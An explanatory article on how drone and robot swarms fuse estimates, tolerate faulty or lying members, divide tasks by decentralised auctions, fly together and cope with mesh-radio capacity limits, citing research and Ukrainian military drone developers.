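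Covariance intersection is a way of combining two estimates without knowing how much they overlap. A covariance describes how large the errors are in each direction and how they are related. Ordinary fusion adds the full weight of both estimates, where the weight is one divided by the square of the error. Covariance intersection gives them shares that add up to one:

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

The two original errors are σ₁ and σ₂, the combined error is σ, and the designer or the software picks ω between 0 and 1 to make σ as small as possible. Two copies of the 10-metre sighting correctly give a combined error of 10 metres for any ω.

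The method can still benefit from combining two estimates that are accurate in different directions. Suppose one drone knows the hiker's position to within 5 metres east–west but only 20 metres north–south, and another has the opposite errors. With ω at a half, the combined error is 6.9 metres in both directions. If the drones' errors were truly independent, ordinary fusion could have correctly given 4.9 metres. The method gives up some precision for safety, which is usually worthwhile when nobody can trace where a report came from. It still relies on each drone reporting its own error accurately.

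### Members that report falsely

A swarm can carry on after losing a drone that simply stops working. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* notes that redundancy protects a swarm against breakdowns that don't influence other robots, but not against faulty or malicious members that do. Engineers call such members Byzantine, a term that covers both a robot with a dirty sensor and one that an enemy has taken over.

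Plain averaging does not protect against either. If the drone that put the hiker at 200 metres has a frozen sensor and keeps sending 200, the other two move their estimates towards that figure in every round until all three agree on it. They would also have agreed on 2,000 if the faulty drone had kept sending that, so their agreement is not evidence that the figure is correct.

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which examines how many liars a group can tolerate if it has to agree on an order. The paper's generals send messengers, but the same difficulty arises with three drones. A lead drone tells drones A and B which side of the valley to search, and A and B check with each other. A hears "east" from the lead, but B claims that the lead told it "west". Either B is lying or the lead has sent two different orders, and A cannot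 tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. A has to obey the lead, in case the lead is honest. By the same reasoning, an honest B that heard "west" has to go west, so a lying lead can always send the two in different directions.

With a fourth drone, the three followers can share the messages they received and take the majority. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* members that send false messages, so 20 drones can tolerate six. The same bound applies to approximate agreement. To agree on a single order, the original algorithm requires nine messages among four drones if one may send false messages, but more than 250 million among 20 drones if six may do so. Later algorithms need far fewer.

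Lamport and colleagues assumed that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it and that it can detect a missing one. Jammed radio links do not meet these conditions. However, signatures that nobody can forge remove the bound. B could no longer invent an order, because it would need the lead's signature. Signatures are now routine, but they prove only who sent a report, so a drone with a bad camera will still send wrong positions with valid signatures.

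For measurements such as a position, robots can discard extreme values. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule in which each robot removes up to *F* of the highest values above its own and up to *F* of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. Suppose a drone estimates 120 metres and receives estimates of 100, 115, 130 and 900 from others. The plain average of all five values is 253. With *F* set to 1, the drone discards the false 900 but also the honest 100, and gets an average of about 122.

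This protection requires extra links. To tolerate *F* robots that send false values in the whole network, each robot needs at least 2*F* neighbours, and even that may not be enough. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight robots in two groups of four, each linked to the three others in its group and to two in the other group. If all eight robots send their true values, but one group holds the value 100, the other holds 200 and *F* is 2, every robot discards both values from the other group as extreme, and the groups never agree.

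The robots are guaranteed to agree if, for every possible pair of separate subgroups, enough robots in the pair have more than *F* neighbours outside their own subgroup. For 20 robots there are about 1.7 billion such pairs, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check an arbitrary network. Checking would be harder still in a swarm whose links change as it flies. Designers can instead start with a small network that meets the condition, and keep meeting it as the network grows by giving each new robot enough links to those already there.

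The number of liars a group can tolerate also depends on whether they can tell different neighbours different things. The theorems in the 2013 paper imply that 20 fully connected robots can tolerate nine liars if each liar has to broadcast one value to everybody, but only six if it can send each neighbour a separate value. Six is again the limit that Lamport and colleagues found. An open broadcast that all members hear is therefore a modest safeguard.

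LeBlanc and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of 14 robots, one of them malicious. Under plain averaging, the malicious robot pulled the others outside the range of their original values. The discard rule prevented this, even when about half the links failed in nine out of ten steps, though agreement took longer. The malicious robot could still steer the group to any value inside the honest range. If honest drones place the hiker between 100 and 200 metres away, for example, one malicious drone can choose where in that range the group will look.

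A rule that discards outliers suits quantities that every drone can measure, such as the wind, but it is dangerous in a search. If only one drone in nine finds the hiker, its report is the outlier, and the rule discards it. The swarm can send another drone to check a rare sighting, but this takes minutes of flight rather than fractions of a second of computing.

### Trials with faulty and lying robots

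Most experiments use a much simpler task than finding a person. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) simulated robots that drive over a floor of black and white tiles and must agree on what share of the tiles is white. They compared plain averaging, the discard rule and a blockchain, a record that every robot keeps a copy of and no single robot can alter. A program stored in the blockchain collects and combines the readings. Strobel and colleagues point out that one robot that always reports the same value can control the result of plain averaging, and that the discard rule fails when there are more than *F* faulty robots or when one robot invents many identities. They report that the blockchain let the robots reach agreement despite faulty members and could also prevent robots from forging identities.

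In the simulations, the record grew to an average of 6.8 megabytes, which is small enough for many research robots to store. Its weakness is that robots out of range of one another build different versions. When they meet again, they keep the version that took more computing work to produce, and entries from the discarded version go back into a queue. In the meantime, parts of the swarm may act on different information.

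Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, from the same Brussels laboratory, found limits to a later version of this defence in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026). In that version, robots must deposit digital tokens with each report, and those whose reports are close to the group's estimate earn tokens, so persistent outliers eventually run out. But when half of the original robots were faulty, the group's estimate was wrong from the start, and the program rejected honest newcomers as outliers. The defence also failed against robots that falsified their reports only slightly.

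The replacement lets the robots vote on which members to remove. Each robot applies its own test, which the others cannot see, and submits a list of suspects. The program removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. A newcomer must contribute a set number of valid readings before it can vote. With a probation of ten readings, the swarm generally caught faulty robots at least as well as with a probation of one, and removed fewer honest robots by mistake. Robots that gave subtly false readings remained hard to catch, and in the trial that began with them in the swarm, they still made up about a third of it.

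Zakir and colleagues grouped the white tiles in two corners so that robots in different places saw different things. This made some accurate reports look false. The same would happen over a real valley, where drones above forest and drones above bare rock would correctly report different things. Nearly all the results come from simulation, with demonstrations by real robots in a one-square-metre arena.

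*Swarm Oracle* (2025) reports more extensive trials with real robots, some of which the researchers had programmed as attackers. In one kind of attack, robots blocked the others' line of sight and switched on blue lights to disrupt their cameras. There were also unplanned faults, such as robots getting stuck because of poor obstacle sensors or wheels. The researchers stopped the experiment to repair lasting damage, such as broken motors, so that faults would not accumulate and bias the results. A swarm in the field would have to keep operating with such damage.

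A member can also do harm without sending any false message. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) studies a surveillance task in which robots spread out to watch an area and adjust to one another's positions. A hostile robot reports its position accurately but moves in ways that draw the others out of place. Checks on the values robots send cannot catch it, so detection has to be based on its movements.

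### Building the picture in layers

A layered design is one way to avoid the slow spread of information from neighbour to neighbour. Jia and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which each layer runs its own OODA loop. In their main example, the shared picture is a map of which radio frequencies are usable where. Each swarm builds a local map and uses it to pick its frequencies. An "edge" layer merges the maps of several swarms into a regional one, and a "cloud" layer merges the regional maps into a global one, adding terrain and a model of interference. A swarm that detects something abnormal responds at once and reports upwards, and the higher layers send back adjustments.

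The layers run on different timescales. The drones handle anything urgent, such as avoiding a collision, while the cloud processes data in batches, which adds delay. Jia and colleagues suggest that the system could reduce this delay by predicting and storing some of the data in advance. They also want the loops to run on virtual network functions instead of fixed equipment. These functions are software that operators can move between machines.

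In a simulated search for moving targets by Jia and colleagues, the three-layer design outperformed both drones working alone and a two-layer version without the cloud. In another simulation, which ran the loop for one to eight cycles, more cycles brought fewer errors and a higher score for service quality. That score combines delay with energy use and bandwidth, so it does not show how much time the extra cycles added. Neither simulation measured how accurate the merged spectrum map was. They list unreliable links, security and the balance between autonomy and human supervision as open challenges.

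Layers shorten the path between distant drones, but they make the machine that merges the reports a more valuable target, since a false regional map reaches every swarm below that machine. They can also bring back double counting. If a swarm merges the regional map into its local one and then reports the result upwards, the edge layer receives the swarm's earlier sightings again as if they were new.

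## How a swarm divides its tasks and moves together

Once the members of a swarm agree on where things are, they must decide which of them goes where and how to get there without colliding. Engineers call the first problem task allocation. The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of drones and tasks. Three drones searching ten areas between them have about 240 million possible plans if the order in which each drone visits its areas matters. A decentralised swarm has to find a good plan without first collecting every drone's position, battery level and view of the areas in one place.

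### An auction without an auctioneer

The standard method for dividing tasks among robots is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still describes it as a cornerstone of the field. The algorithm is easiest to follow in its simpler form, in which each robot holds one task at a time.

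Every robot keeps a table that lists, for each task, the highest bid it has heard of and the robot that made it. A robot works out what each task is worth to it, for instance by valuing a nearby area above a distant one. From the tasks on which it can beat the recorded bid, it picks the one it values most and enters its name and bid. It then sends the changed entries to its neighbours. When a neighbour's table shows a higher bid, the robot copies that bid into its own table. A fixed rule breaks ties, for example in favour of the lower serial number. An outbid robot gives up the task and bids on another. In the version described in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), robots also pass on other robots' bids, so a bid can travel beyond the bidder's radio range.

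This is also a consensus algorithm, but each robot keeps the largest number it has received instead of moving towards an average. Receiving the same bid more than once therefore doesn't affect the result. The largest number reaches every robot after at most as many rounds of messages as there are links between the two robots farthest apart, while averaging only gets closer and closer to its result.

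Suppose aircraft A and B have two areas to search for the missing hiker, and each has time to search only one. Each aircraft calculates a value for each area from the chance of finding him there and the battery power needed to fly there. B is low on battery and far from area 2, so it gives that area a low value.

| Value of searching | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 10 | 9 |
| Aircraft B | 9 | 1 |

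Both aircraft first bid on area 1. When they exchange messages, A's bid of 10 beats B's 9, so B switches to area 2, which nobody has claimed. The total value is 10 + 1 = 11. The best assignment sends A to area 2 and B to area 1, for a total of 9 + 9 = 18. The auction doesn't find it because it is greedy, meaning that it awards the highest single bid first, even if that lowers the group's total.

If no messages get through, both aircraft search area 1 and neither searches area 2. If the hiker is in area 2, nobody finds him, even though both aircraft worked perfectly and each made the best choice it could with the information it had. This result is worse than the assignment worth 11, which scores lower than the one worth 18 but still covers both areas.

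In this case the aircraft could easily reach 18 if each one bid the amount it would lose by taking its second choice instead of its first. B would bid 8 and A would bid 1, so B would win area 1. In a larger group, though, another robot may take a robot's second choice. The robots then have to recalculate their bids and send more messages.

### What the guarantees cover

Choi and colleagues proved that the robots always reach a conflict-free assignment, in which no two of them hold the same task. In the one-task version, no robot can beat the highest bid, so its task is settled once that bid has reached everybody. The highest bid among the remaining robots and tasks is settled next, and so on. If the tasks and links stay the same, the number of rounds is at most the number of awards multiplied by the number of links between the two robots farthest apart. Twenty robots with 20 tasks could need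 up to 380 rounds if they communicate in a line, but no more than 20 if they can all hear each other.

The second guarantee is that the total value will be at least 50% of the best possible. Each time the auction gives a task to a robot, it rules out at most two assignments in the best plan, one involving that robot and one involving that task. Neither can be worth more than the winning bid, or it would have won. In the example, awarding area 1 to A for 10 points rules out two assignments worth 9 each, but the auction still reaches 61% of the best total. If A instead valued the areas at 10 and 9.9, and B valued them at 9.9 and zero, the auction would produce 10 points out of a possible 19.8, or just over 50%.

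Both results depend on what Choi and colleagues call reasonable assumptions about how robots score tasks. The main one, according to *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024), is that a task must not become more valuable to a robot because the robot already has other tasks. Searching usually meets this condition, because every extra area leaves less battery for the next. Delivering a first-aid kit may not meet it if the drone has to collect the kit from a depot first, because the delivery becomes valuable only once the drone has taken on the collection.

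The robots can avoid conflicts without having identical pictures of the situation because they compare bids, not the data behind them. This helps when messages arrive late. However, the 50% guarantee measures value by the robots' scores, so it is only as good as those scores. If A has wrongly concluded that the hiker is probably in area 1, it will bid high, win the area and search it, and the assignment will be bad even though it causes no conflict. A similar problem arises when robots differ in ways that their bids do not reflect. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the conventional algorithm assumes identical robots, which is often untrue in practice.

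In the full algorithm, a drone can line up several areas, and this list is the "bundle" in the name. The drone tries each available area at every position in its planned route and adds the one that most increases the route's value. If it adds areas 1, 2 and 3 in that order and then loses area 1 to a higher bid, it must also release areas 2 and 3, because it calculated those bids assuming it would also visit area 1. Other drones may have stayed away from areas 2 and 3 because of its bids, so one late message can start a new round of bidding across the group.

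The rule that the highest bid wins fails when a robot gives up an area, because its old bid remains in every robot's table and no robot with a lower bid will claim the area. Robots therefore need to send release messages. In the 2026 benchmark, a release removes only the outdated claim that it matches and cannot erase a stronger bid from another robot. The benchmark's multi-task version also stores a time stamp with each bid.

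Later variants of the algorithm address some of its practical limits. An asynchronous version lets robots communicate at different times instead of in step, and *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends that version for real-time use. According to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), one event-driven variant needs 52% less communication and allocates tasks equally well. Other variants handle tasks that need more than one robot. A different algorithm raises the guaranteed minimum to 63% for some kinds of scores, but in the two-aircraft example that would be about 11.3 points, hardly more than the greedy auction achieves.

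Tasks that appear or change during a mission remain difficult to assign. In a search, the list of tasks changes constantly, because each new warm spot adds one and each searched area removes one. The proofs show that the group reaches agreement only when the tasks stay fixed for long enough. If new tasks arrive faster than bids can spread, the drones may never agree, and designers must choose between letting them keep slightly outdated assignments and having them change course repeatedly.

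### Three rules for flying together

An auction gives each drone a destination but does not keep the drones apart on the way. Most work on this problem goes back to Craig Reynolds, a computer animator. In 1987 he showed that simulated birds flock convincingly, without a leader or any knowledge of the flock's shape, if each one follows three rules. Each bird moves away from neighbours that are too close (separation), matches the speed and direction of those around it (alignment), and moves towards the group when it drifts off (cohesion).

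Unlike simulated birds, which can turn instantly and know exactly where their neighbours are, drones have momentum, their position readings may be off by metres, and their messages arrive late. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues note in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018) that flocks that are stable in idealised simulations tend to oscillate and break up in reality. As in delayed averaging, drones overshoot because they react to positions their neighbours have already left.

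Their solution starts from the distance a drone needs to brake. A drone that can slow down by *a* metres per second every second can lose a speed of

√(2 × *a* × *d*)

within a distance *d*. With *a* at 4, it can lose 4 metres per second in two metres and 8 metres per second in eight metres. The alignment rule allows two drones to differ in velocity by about as much as they could correct in the space between them, and reduces any difference beyond that. Close neighbours must therefore match almost perfectly, while distant ones have some freedom. Delay increases the space they need. If two drones approach each other at 8 metres per second and their messages are a second old, they lose eight metres before either reacts.

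The rules contain many adjustable numbers that affect one another, such as how far repulsion reaches and how strongly it acts. Vásárhelyi and colleagues chose them with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries sets of candidate values, keeps those that work and varies them. They tested each set by simulating 100 drones flying around a square with sides of 250 metres for ten minutes, with substantial noise and a one-second communication delay. The score was the product of six measures, so a set that failed completely on one of them scored zero. The measures included the risk of collision, how well the drones' velocities matched and whether any drone had lost contact with the group. A search of 15,000 sets took two to six days on a supercomputer.

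The best candidates scored 0.92 out of 1 at a flocking speed of 4 metres per second and 0.80 at 8. When Vásárhelyi and colleagues ran each of these another 100 times, the averages fell to 0.81 and 0.73, and drones occasionally collided. The algorithm had selected for dense flocks, because a tight flock scores better on staying connected and flying in step. For the real flights, they increased the spacing by hand and accepted somewhat looser coordination. They also found, unexpectedly, that a gentle repulsion over a longer distance worked better than a strong one at close range.

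In 2014, Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew ten drones outdoors in a circular area, but the drones' paths were visibly unsteady. By 2018, the group could fly 30 at 8 metres per second in a confined space. These drones avoided obstacles and one another without a leader or orders from a ground station. The researchers called this the largest outdoor flock of its kind at the time. Light shows already used more than 1,000 drones, but those followed programmed paths or were centrally controlled. *Chattering drone swarms, synchronized flight*, a statement from ELTE, the researchers' university in Budapest, mentions 1,000 drones flying without collisions, but only in simulation.

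In 2022, Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China flew ten drones through a bamboo forest, around branches and bushes and over uneven ground, as ScienceAlert reported. Each drone carried stereo cameras and a computer that processed the images and communicated with the other drones, according to DroneXL (2022). The Hungarian flock was three times as large, but the forest was more cluttered and demanded more of each drone's perception.

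Companies now sell many military products as swarms, but some specialists think the label is wrong. After three years of interviews with at least a hundred experts, Bates and Quick (2025) wrote in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could* that they had seen no evidence of true drone swarming anywhere. By their standard, the members of a swarm must keep a shared picture of the situation synchronised and decide jointly what to do next, even when some members fail and jamming cuts their links to headquarters. They exclude groups that follow a lead drone, and do not count a hundred drones as a swarm merely because one person operates them. They also argue that better AI on each drone will not be enough, because drones with conflicting pictures of the situation still cannot act together.

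Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software she and her co-authors urge the Pentagon to buy, so she has an interest in the conclusion. The word "anywhere" also seems too strong unless one accepts their definition, since the Budapest drones had no leader and coordinated among themselves. But those drones only had to fly together, so their flights are weak evidence that a group can also maintain a detailed shared picture and reassign tasks as they change, which a military buyer would probably expect.

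### Rules that a program learns

An evolutionary algorithm can tune how drones search as well as how they fly. In their master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *The American Way of Swarm*, US Air Force officers Schuety and Will (2018) tried this in a computer wargame about defending a base. The base is in the middle of a map 7.6 miles across, divided into 76 by 76 tiles. Fifty unarmed drones search the surroundings for 150 small enemy teams that approach from five places. When a drone finds a team, the game assumes that other friendly forces deal with it. Every hit on the base adds 1% to the damage, which has no cap and can exceed 100%.

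The drones coordinate through a digital version of the ants' scent trail. Each keeps a map of "heat", which shows how urgently each tile needs a visit. A drone that finds an enemy team adds heat around that spot, which attracts others. A drone that has just searched a tile cools it, and the heat gradually returns as the search goes out of date. At each turn, a drone either moves towards the hottest tile next to it, staying put if its own is hottest, or picks a direction at random.

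Six numbers between 0 and 1 control this behaviour. They set how often a drone moves at random, how fast heat returns, how much heat a discovery adds, how far that heat spreads, how much a search cools a tile and how far from the base the drones may go. At three decimal places, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, too many to try them all. Schuety and Will started with 100 combinations and tested them in games against 100 versions of the attackers, which had six numbers of their own. After each generation, the program kept the best tenth and replaced the rest with mixtures of the winners, slightly altered copies and new random combinations. The two sides took turns to adapt. The final experiment took two days and 780,000 games, each simulating five hours in about ten milliseconds.

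With the winning numbers, the drones moved at random about a fifth of the time, which led them to places their maps did not recommend. A discovery added nearly the maximum amount of heat. A search cooled a tile only slightly, so another drone soon checked it again, which is sensible when a single drone can miss things. Schuety and Will could explain these results because they had chosen what the six numbers meant. They avoided neural networks partly because an operator would find the result harder to understand and trust, although a network might have learned a wider range of behaviour.

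Training reduced average damage to the base by a reported 78–82%. Against the same strong set of attackers, average damage fell from just over 120% with the untrained drones to 41% with the trained ones. That is a drop of about 79 percentage points, so the published range appears to be in points. In relative terms, damage fell by about two thirds, which is still a large improvement.

The starting point also makes the gain look bigger than it is. The untrained drones used settings spread almost at random over the whole range, including many that no engineer would choose. Simply picking the best ten of the first 100 combinations brought the damage down to 70%, which accounts for about 50 of the 79 points. The next 29 generations added the other 29 points. Schuety and Will did not compare the trained drones with a search pattern designed by an experienced officer or with a central planner, so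 their experiment shows that tuning local rules helps, but not that learned rules are better than the alternatives.

### Why gains in simulation may not transfer

A program that learns in a simulation can adapt to the simulation's simplifications. In the wargame, messages always arrive and no enemy jams them, so all the drones have nearly the same heat map. A strong signal after each discovery works well there. With patchy radio links, some drones would rush to a discovery while others kept using old maps, and the best settings could be quite different. The game also has no bystanders. Schuety and Will assumed that software on the drones could already tell hostile people from everyone else, which may be the hardest part of the real task. They left out wind, darkness and the mechanics of flight, and did not test the trained rules on real drones.

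The attackers also adapted to the game's peculiarities. They learned to attack immediately, because the drones took off in stages and only 15 of the 50 were in the air when an early attack began. A real force could change its launch schedule, which would remove this advantage and some of the reason for the defenders' settings. The map never changed, although the attackers' starting points did. Damage rose most when attackers started in the north-west, probably because the terrain there made them harder to find. The very low p-values in the thesis mean that chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the trained and untrained drones in this game, but they don't show that the game is realistic.

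Schuety and Will recommend two kinds of further test. In the first, designers change an assumption, such as the enemy's range, train a new opponent under the new assumption, and see how badly the original drones do against it. In the second, they fly real drones with the trained rules and use the results to correct the model. The Budapest group had an advantage here because it included delay and noise in its simulation from the start and then tested the outcome outdoors, but it still had to adjust the spacing by hand.

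Local rules can also produce group behaviour that nobody wanted. In the wargame, this happened when each discovery spread heat too far. Soon almost every tile was hot, so the map no longer showed which places were urgent, and the drones wandered more or less at random. Checking any single drone would have found no fault, because each was still following its rules correctly. Similarly, army ants that lose the main trail can follow one another in a circle, sometimes until they die.

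Such effects are hard to predict from the rules alone because they depend on how many members the swarm has and how often they meet. A setting that works for 20 drones may make too much of the map hot when 50 use it. Designers can look for these problems by running many simulations that vary the number of drones, the delays and the starting positions. During a mission, an operator can monitor the whole group, for example by checking how much of the map is hot or how many drones are searching ground that others have just covered. If these measures show a problem, the operator can tell the group to reset its maps or return to a simple fixed search pattern.

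### When a robot only partly fails

The more members a swarm has, the more likely at least one is to have a fault, although people often describe swarms as robust because they have members to spare. If each robot has a 99% chance of getting through a mission, and failures are independent, the chance that none of 100 fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance is about 90% for ten robots and below 1% for 500.

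This need not matter if failed robots drop out. Suppose a search needs 97 working drones out of 100. The chance that no more than three fail is about 98%, so the group is nearly as reliable as a single drone, even though it will probably lose at least one. But if one faulty drone can hold back all the others, the group succeeds only when none fail, and the chance of that is 37%.

Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Alan Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied small robots that had to move together towards a light beacon. No robot could determine which way to go. Each turned back when it lost touch with the others, and robots that could see the beacon kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than those in the shade. These two behaviours together made the group drift towards the beacon.

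Bjerknes and Winfield then caused failures on purpose. The other robots could go round a completely dead robot and leave it behind. But a robot with dead motors and working signals held the swarm back, because its neighbours still treated it as a member of the group and turned back whenever they began to lose contact with it. With such partial failures, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew. The experiment covered only one task and one set of rules, and a group that does not need to stay together would suffer less. Even so, the result is a clear counterexample to the belief that swarms are robust and scalable by default.

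The auction for search areas has the same weakness. If a drone loses all power, the others detect that it has stopped transmitting and can bid for its area. If damaged propellers force it to land but its radio still works, it may keep broadcasting that it holds the winning bid. The others then stay away, and the area goes unsearched. A drone with a broken camera can be even more harmful, because it flies its route normally and marks every area as empty.

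One remedy is for a robot to turn a partial failure into a complete one by switching off its signals when the movement it measures does not match the movement it ordered from its motors. The fault may also affect this test, so neighbours should check too, and ignore a robot that, for example, reports that it is moving but has given the same position for several minutes. In an auction, a claim should expire unless its owner reports progress. If a cell takes five minutes to search and the drone has not finished after eight, the others can reopen the bidding, whether or not its radio works. Progress reports do not reveal a broken camera, but a second visit by another drone can. The trained drones in the wargame often made such visits because each search cooled a tile only slightly.

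Checks like these are useful even if they miss some faults. If they catch nine out of ten faults in time, each robot's chance of an undetected fault falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that a group of 100 has none rises from 37% to 90%. However, they sometimes exclude a healthy robot. A drone that hovers over a warm spot to inspect it can easily seem stuck, and if the others ignore its messages then, they may miss a crucial report. Designers can reduce this risk by letting a drone broadcast why it is waiting, or by having a neighbour check on it before the group excludes it.

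All these figures assume that robots fail independently. Drones of the same model share software and a battery type, and they fly in the same weather, so one problem can affect many at once. Spare drones then help little, and a neighbour with the same software error may not detect the fault. Mixing models or software versions makes a common failure less likely, but makes it harder for the drones to bid for tasks on a common scale.

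## Radio links and what a swarm does without them

Working drones can still fail as a group if their radios cannot reach one another. The averaging and auction rules work only while messages arrive, and a radio network can carry only a limited number of them. Designers therefore need to know how much traffic a swarm will produce and decide beforehand what each drone does when it receives no messages.

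### How a mesh relays messages

In a mesh network, every radio can pass on messages for the others. If a drone at the far end of the valley photographs a warm spot and a ridge blocks its link to the search leader, it sends the image to a drone above the ridge, which relays it to the leader. Each transfer from one radio to the next is a hop. When a relay drops out, the radios look for another route. In the Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (October 2026), Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, compares the arrangement to several bucket brigades side by side, so that a bucket can cross to another line if someone leaves. He estimates that relaying lets Russian forces operate drones two, three or perhaps four times as far away as a direct link would.

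Sending data over several hops lowers the data rate. Suppose one link carries 6 megabits per second and all the radios share a channel. Over two hops, the middle drone cannot receive and send at once, so an image gets through at 3 megabits per second. Over three hops, the links have to take turns, and the rate falls to 2 megabits per second. In a longer chain, links that are far enough apart can transmit at the same time, so the rate levels off, but the delay keeps growing.

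The head of a defence company told the Kyiv Independent that Russian drones carry a Chinese radio that can support up to 63 hops. If each hop took 20 milliseconds, a message over 63 hops would take about 1.3 seconds each way, a long delay for someone steering by live video. Bohnert adds that networks are easier to disrupt when their radios are farther apart. A swarm that spreads out to search faster therefore makes its network easier to disrupt.

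### Why more drones can mean less data for each

Adding drones to a mesh adds relays, but it also adds traffic. Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, worked out which effect is stronger. They placed *n* identical radios at random in a fixed area and had each one send data to a randomly chosen destination. The rate available to each radio falls in proportion to

1 / √(*n* log *n*).

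Going from 10 radios to 1,000 cuts the data rate available to each about 17-fold. If ten drones could each send 1 megabit per second across the group, a thousand could each send about 58 kilobits per second. That is enough for position reports but far too little for good live video. With a hundred times as many drones, the whole network would carry only about six times as much data.

The reason lies in the range of each transmission, *r*. A message travelling a distance *L* needs about *L*/*r* hops, so a longer range means less relaying. But while one radio transmits, others near the receiver must not, and the area this blocks grows with *r*². Only about 1/*r*² transmissions can therefore happen at once. Dividing these among *n* radios whose messages each need *L*/*r* hops leaves each radio a share proportional to 1/(*nrL*). Short ranges are better on balance, because the blocked area shrinks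 faster than the number of hops grows. But below a range of about √(log *n*/(π*n*)), some of the scattered radios have no neighbour in range and the network is no longer connected. Putting that minimum range into the formula gives Gupta and Kumar's result.

Gupta and Kumar assumed that the radios stay still and that a perfect scheduler knows every radio's position and all the traffic. Moving drones without such a scheduler can only do worse. Splitting the channel into several smaller ones does not help, and adding relays helps little. By their formula, a network of 100 radios would need almost 4,500 more that only relay traffic to raise each original radio's rate fivefold.

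Franceschetti, Dousse and colleagues later showed, in *On the throughput capacity of random wireless networks*, that randomly scattered radios can each achieve a throughput proportional to 1/√*n*, which reduces the 17-fold drop to a tenfold one. Özgür, Lévêque and Tse (2007) showed that radios can avoid this limit altogether if groups of them cooperate like one large antenna array. The total traffic can then grow in proportion to the number of radios, as TU Berlin's *Capacity Scaling Laws for Large Networks* explains. Such close cooperation would probably be hard to maintain among drones that move and sway.

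Gupta and Kumar themselves pointed out a simpler way to keep the rate per radio from falling, which is to have each radio transmit only to its nearest neighbours, so that distances shrink as the network gets denser. Flocking and averaging need only this kind of traffic, so a swarm built on them can grow without lowering the rate per radio.

Messaging only neighbours partly avoids the limit on radio capacity, but information still has to cross the swarm. Ten drones spread over a square stand about three to a side, and a thousand stand about 32 to a side, so a winning bid needs roughly ten times as many rounds of messages to reach everyone in the larger swarm. The added delay can also disrupt the averaging rule. Messaging neighbours doesn't avoid the limit when every drone must send data to one place. If all the drones send images to a single search leader, they share the capacity of the leader's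 one radio, and each drone's share drops a hundredfold when the swarm grows from 10 drones to 1,000. Drones in a large swarm therefore have to process their images on board and send short reports.

### What Ukrainian developers say about size

Drone builders and analysts in Ukraine describe a limit at much smaller numbers. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article published in the Straits Times, reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because mesh networks are hard to scale up. The Ukrainian company Swarmer told the Economist that it had tested up to 25 drones together. Artem Veselov, in the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi (*Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins*, August 2026), calls coordination among three, eight or 25 drones significant, but far from operating hundreds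 over a large area.

According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Swarmer's system could accept 690 simultaneous connections, a limit the company says it can raise. Logging in that many units is a much easier test than having them reassign tasks over one crowded mesh network.

Yurii Humenchuk, head of the Ukrainian defence company Trident Group, estimates that a fully autonomous swarm is three to five years away. In 24 Канал's *Рої дронів в небі над Україною* ("Drone swarms in the sky over Ukraine"), he warns against confusing a mesh network with a swarm. He says a mesh extends range and withstands interference but does not by itself make drones divide roles among themselves, and that the industry is still building the reliable network that software for dividing roles would need. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, reported in May that Ukraine was looking for local developers of mesh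 modems and that nobody would predict when collaborative drones would arrive in earnest.

None of these people published measurements of how their networks slowed down as drones joined, so their estimates are informed opinions. Two sources outside Ukraine also question whether radio capacity is the main obstacle. Bates and Quick asked 25 US Army officers and civilian modernisation specialists what prevents a reliable shared picture at the front, and all 25 named bandwidth. Bates and Quick disagree, because they think more bandwidth would improve drones' access to a picture held on distant servers but wouldn't give them the local software to maintain one among themselves. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that engineers once dismissed such operations because the signals would collide, but that better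 signal management has since changed this. It claims one operator can now control 100 drones.

The disagreement is partly about what the drones send. A hundred drones that follow planned routes and report their positions put little load on a mesh, but 25 that keep renegotiating tasks and streaming video may overload it. Gupta and Kumar's result partly supports Bates and Quick, because keeping traffic local helps a large swarm more than a somewhat faster radio does. But local software still has to exchange its updates over the same channel.

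### When the network splits in two

Sometimes no route remains between parts of a network, and it splits into groups that cannot reach each other. This split, called a partition, forces a choice between consistency (every answer reflects the latest update, as if there were only one copy of the data) and availability (every request gets an answer). Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested in 2000 that a web service cannot guarantee both of these and also tolerate partitions. Gilbert and Lynch proved him right in 2002 in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and engineers now call the result the CAP theorem.

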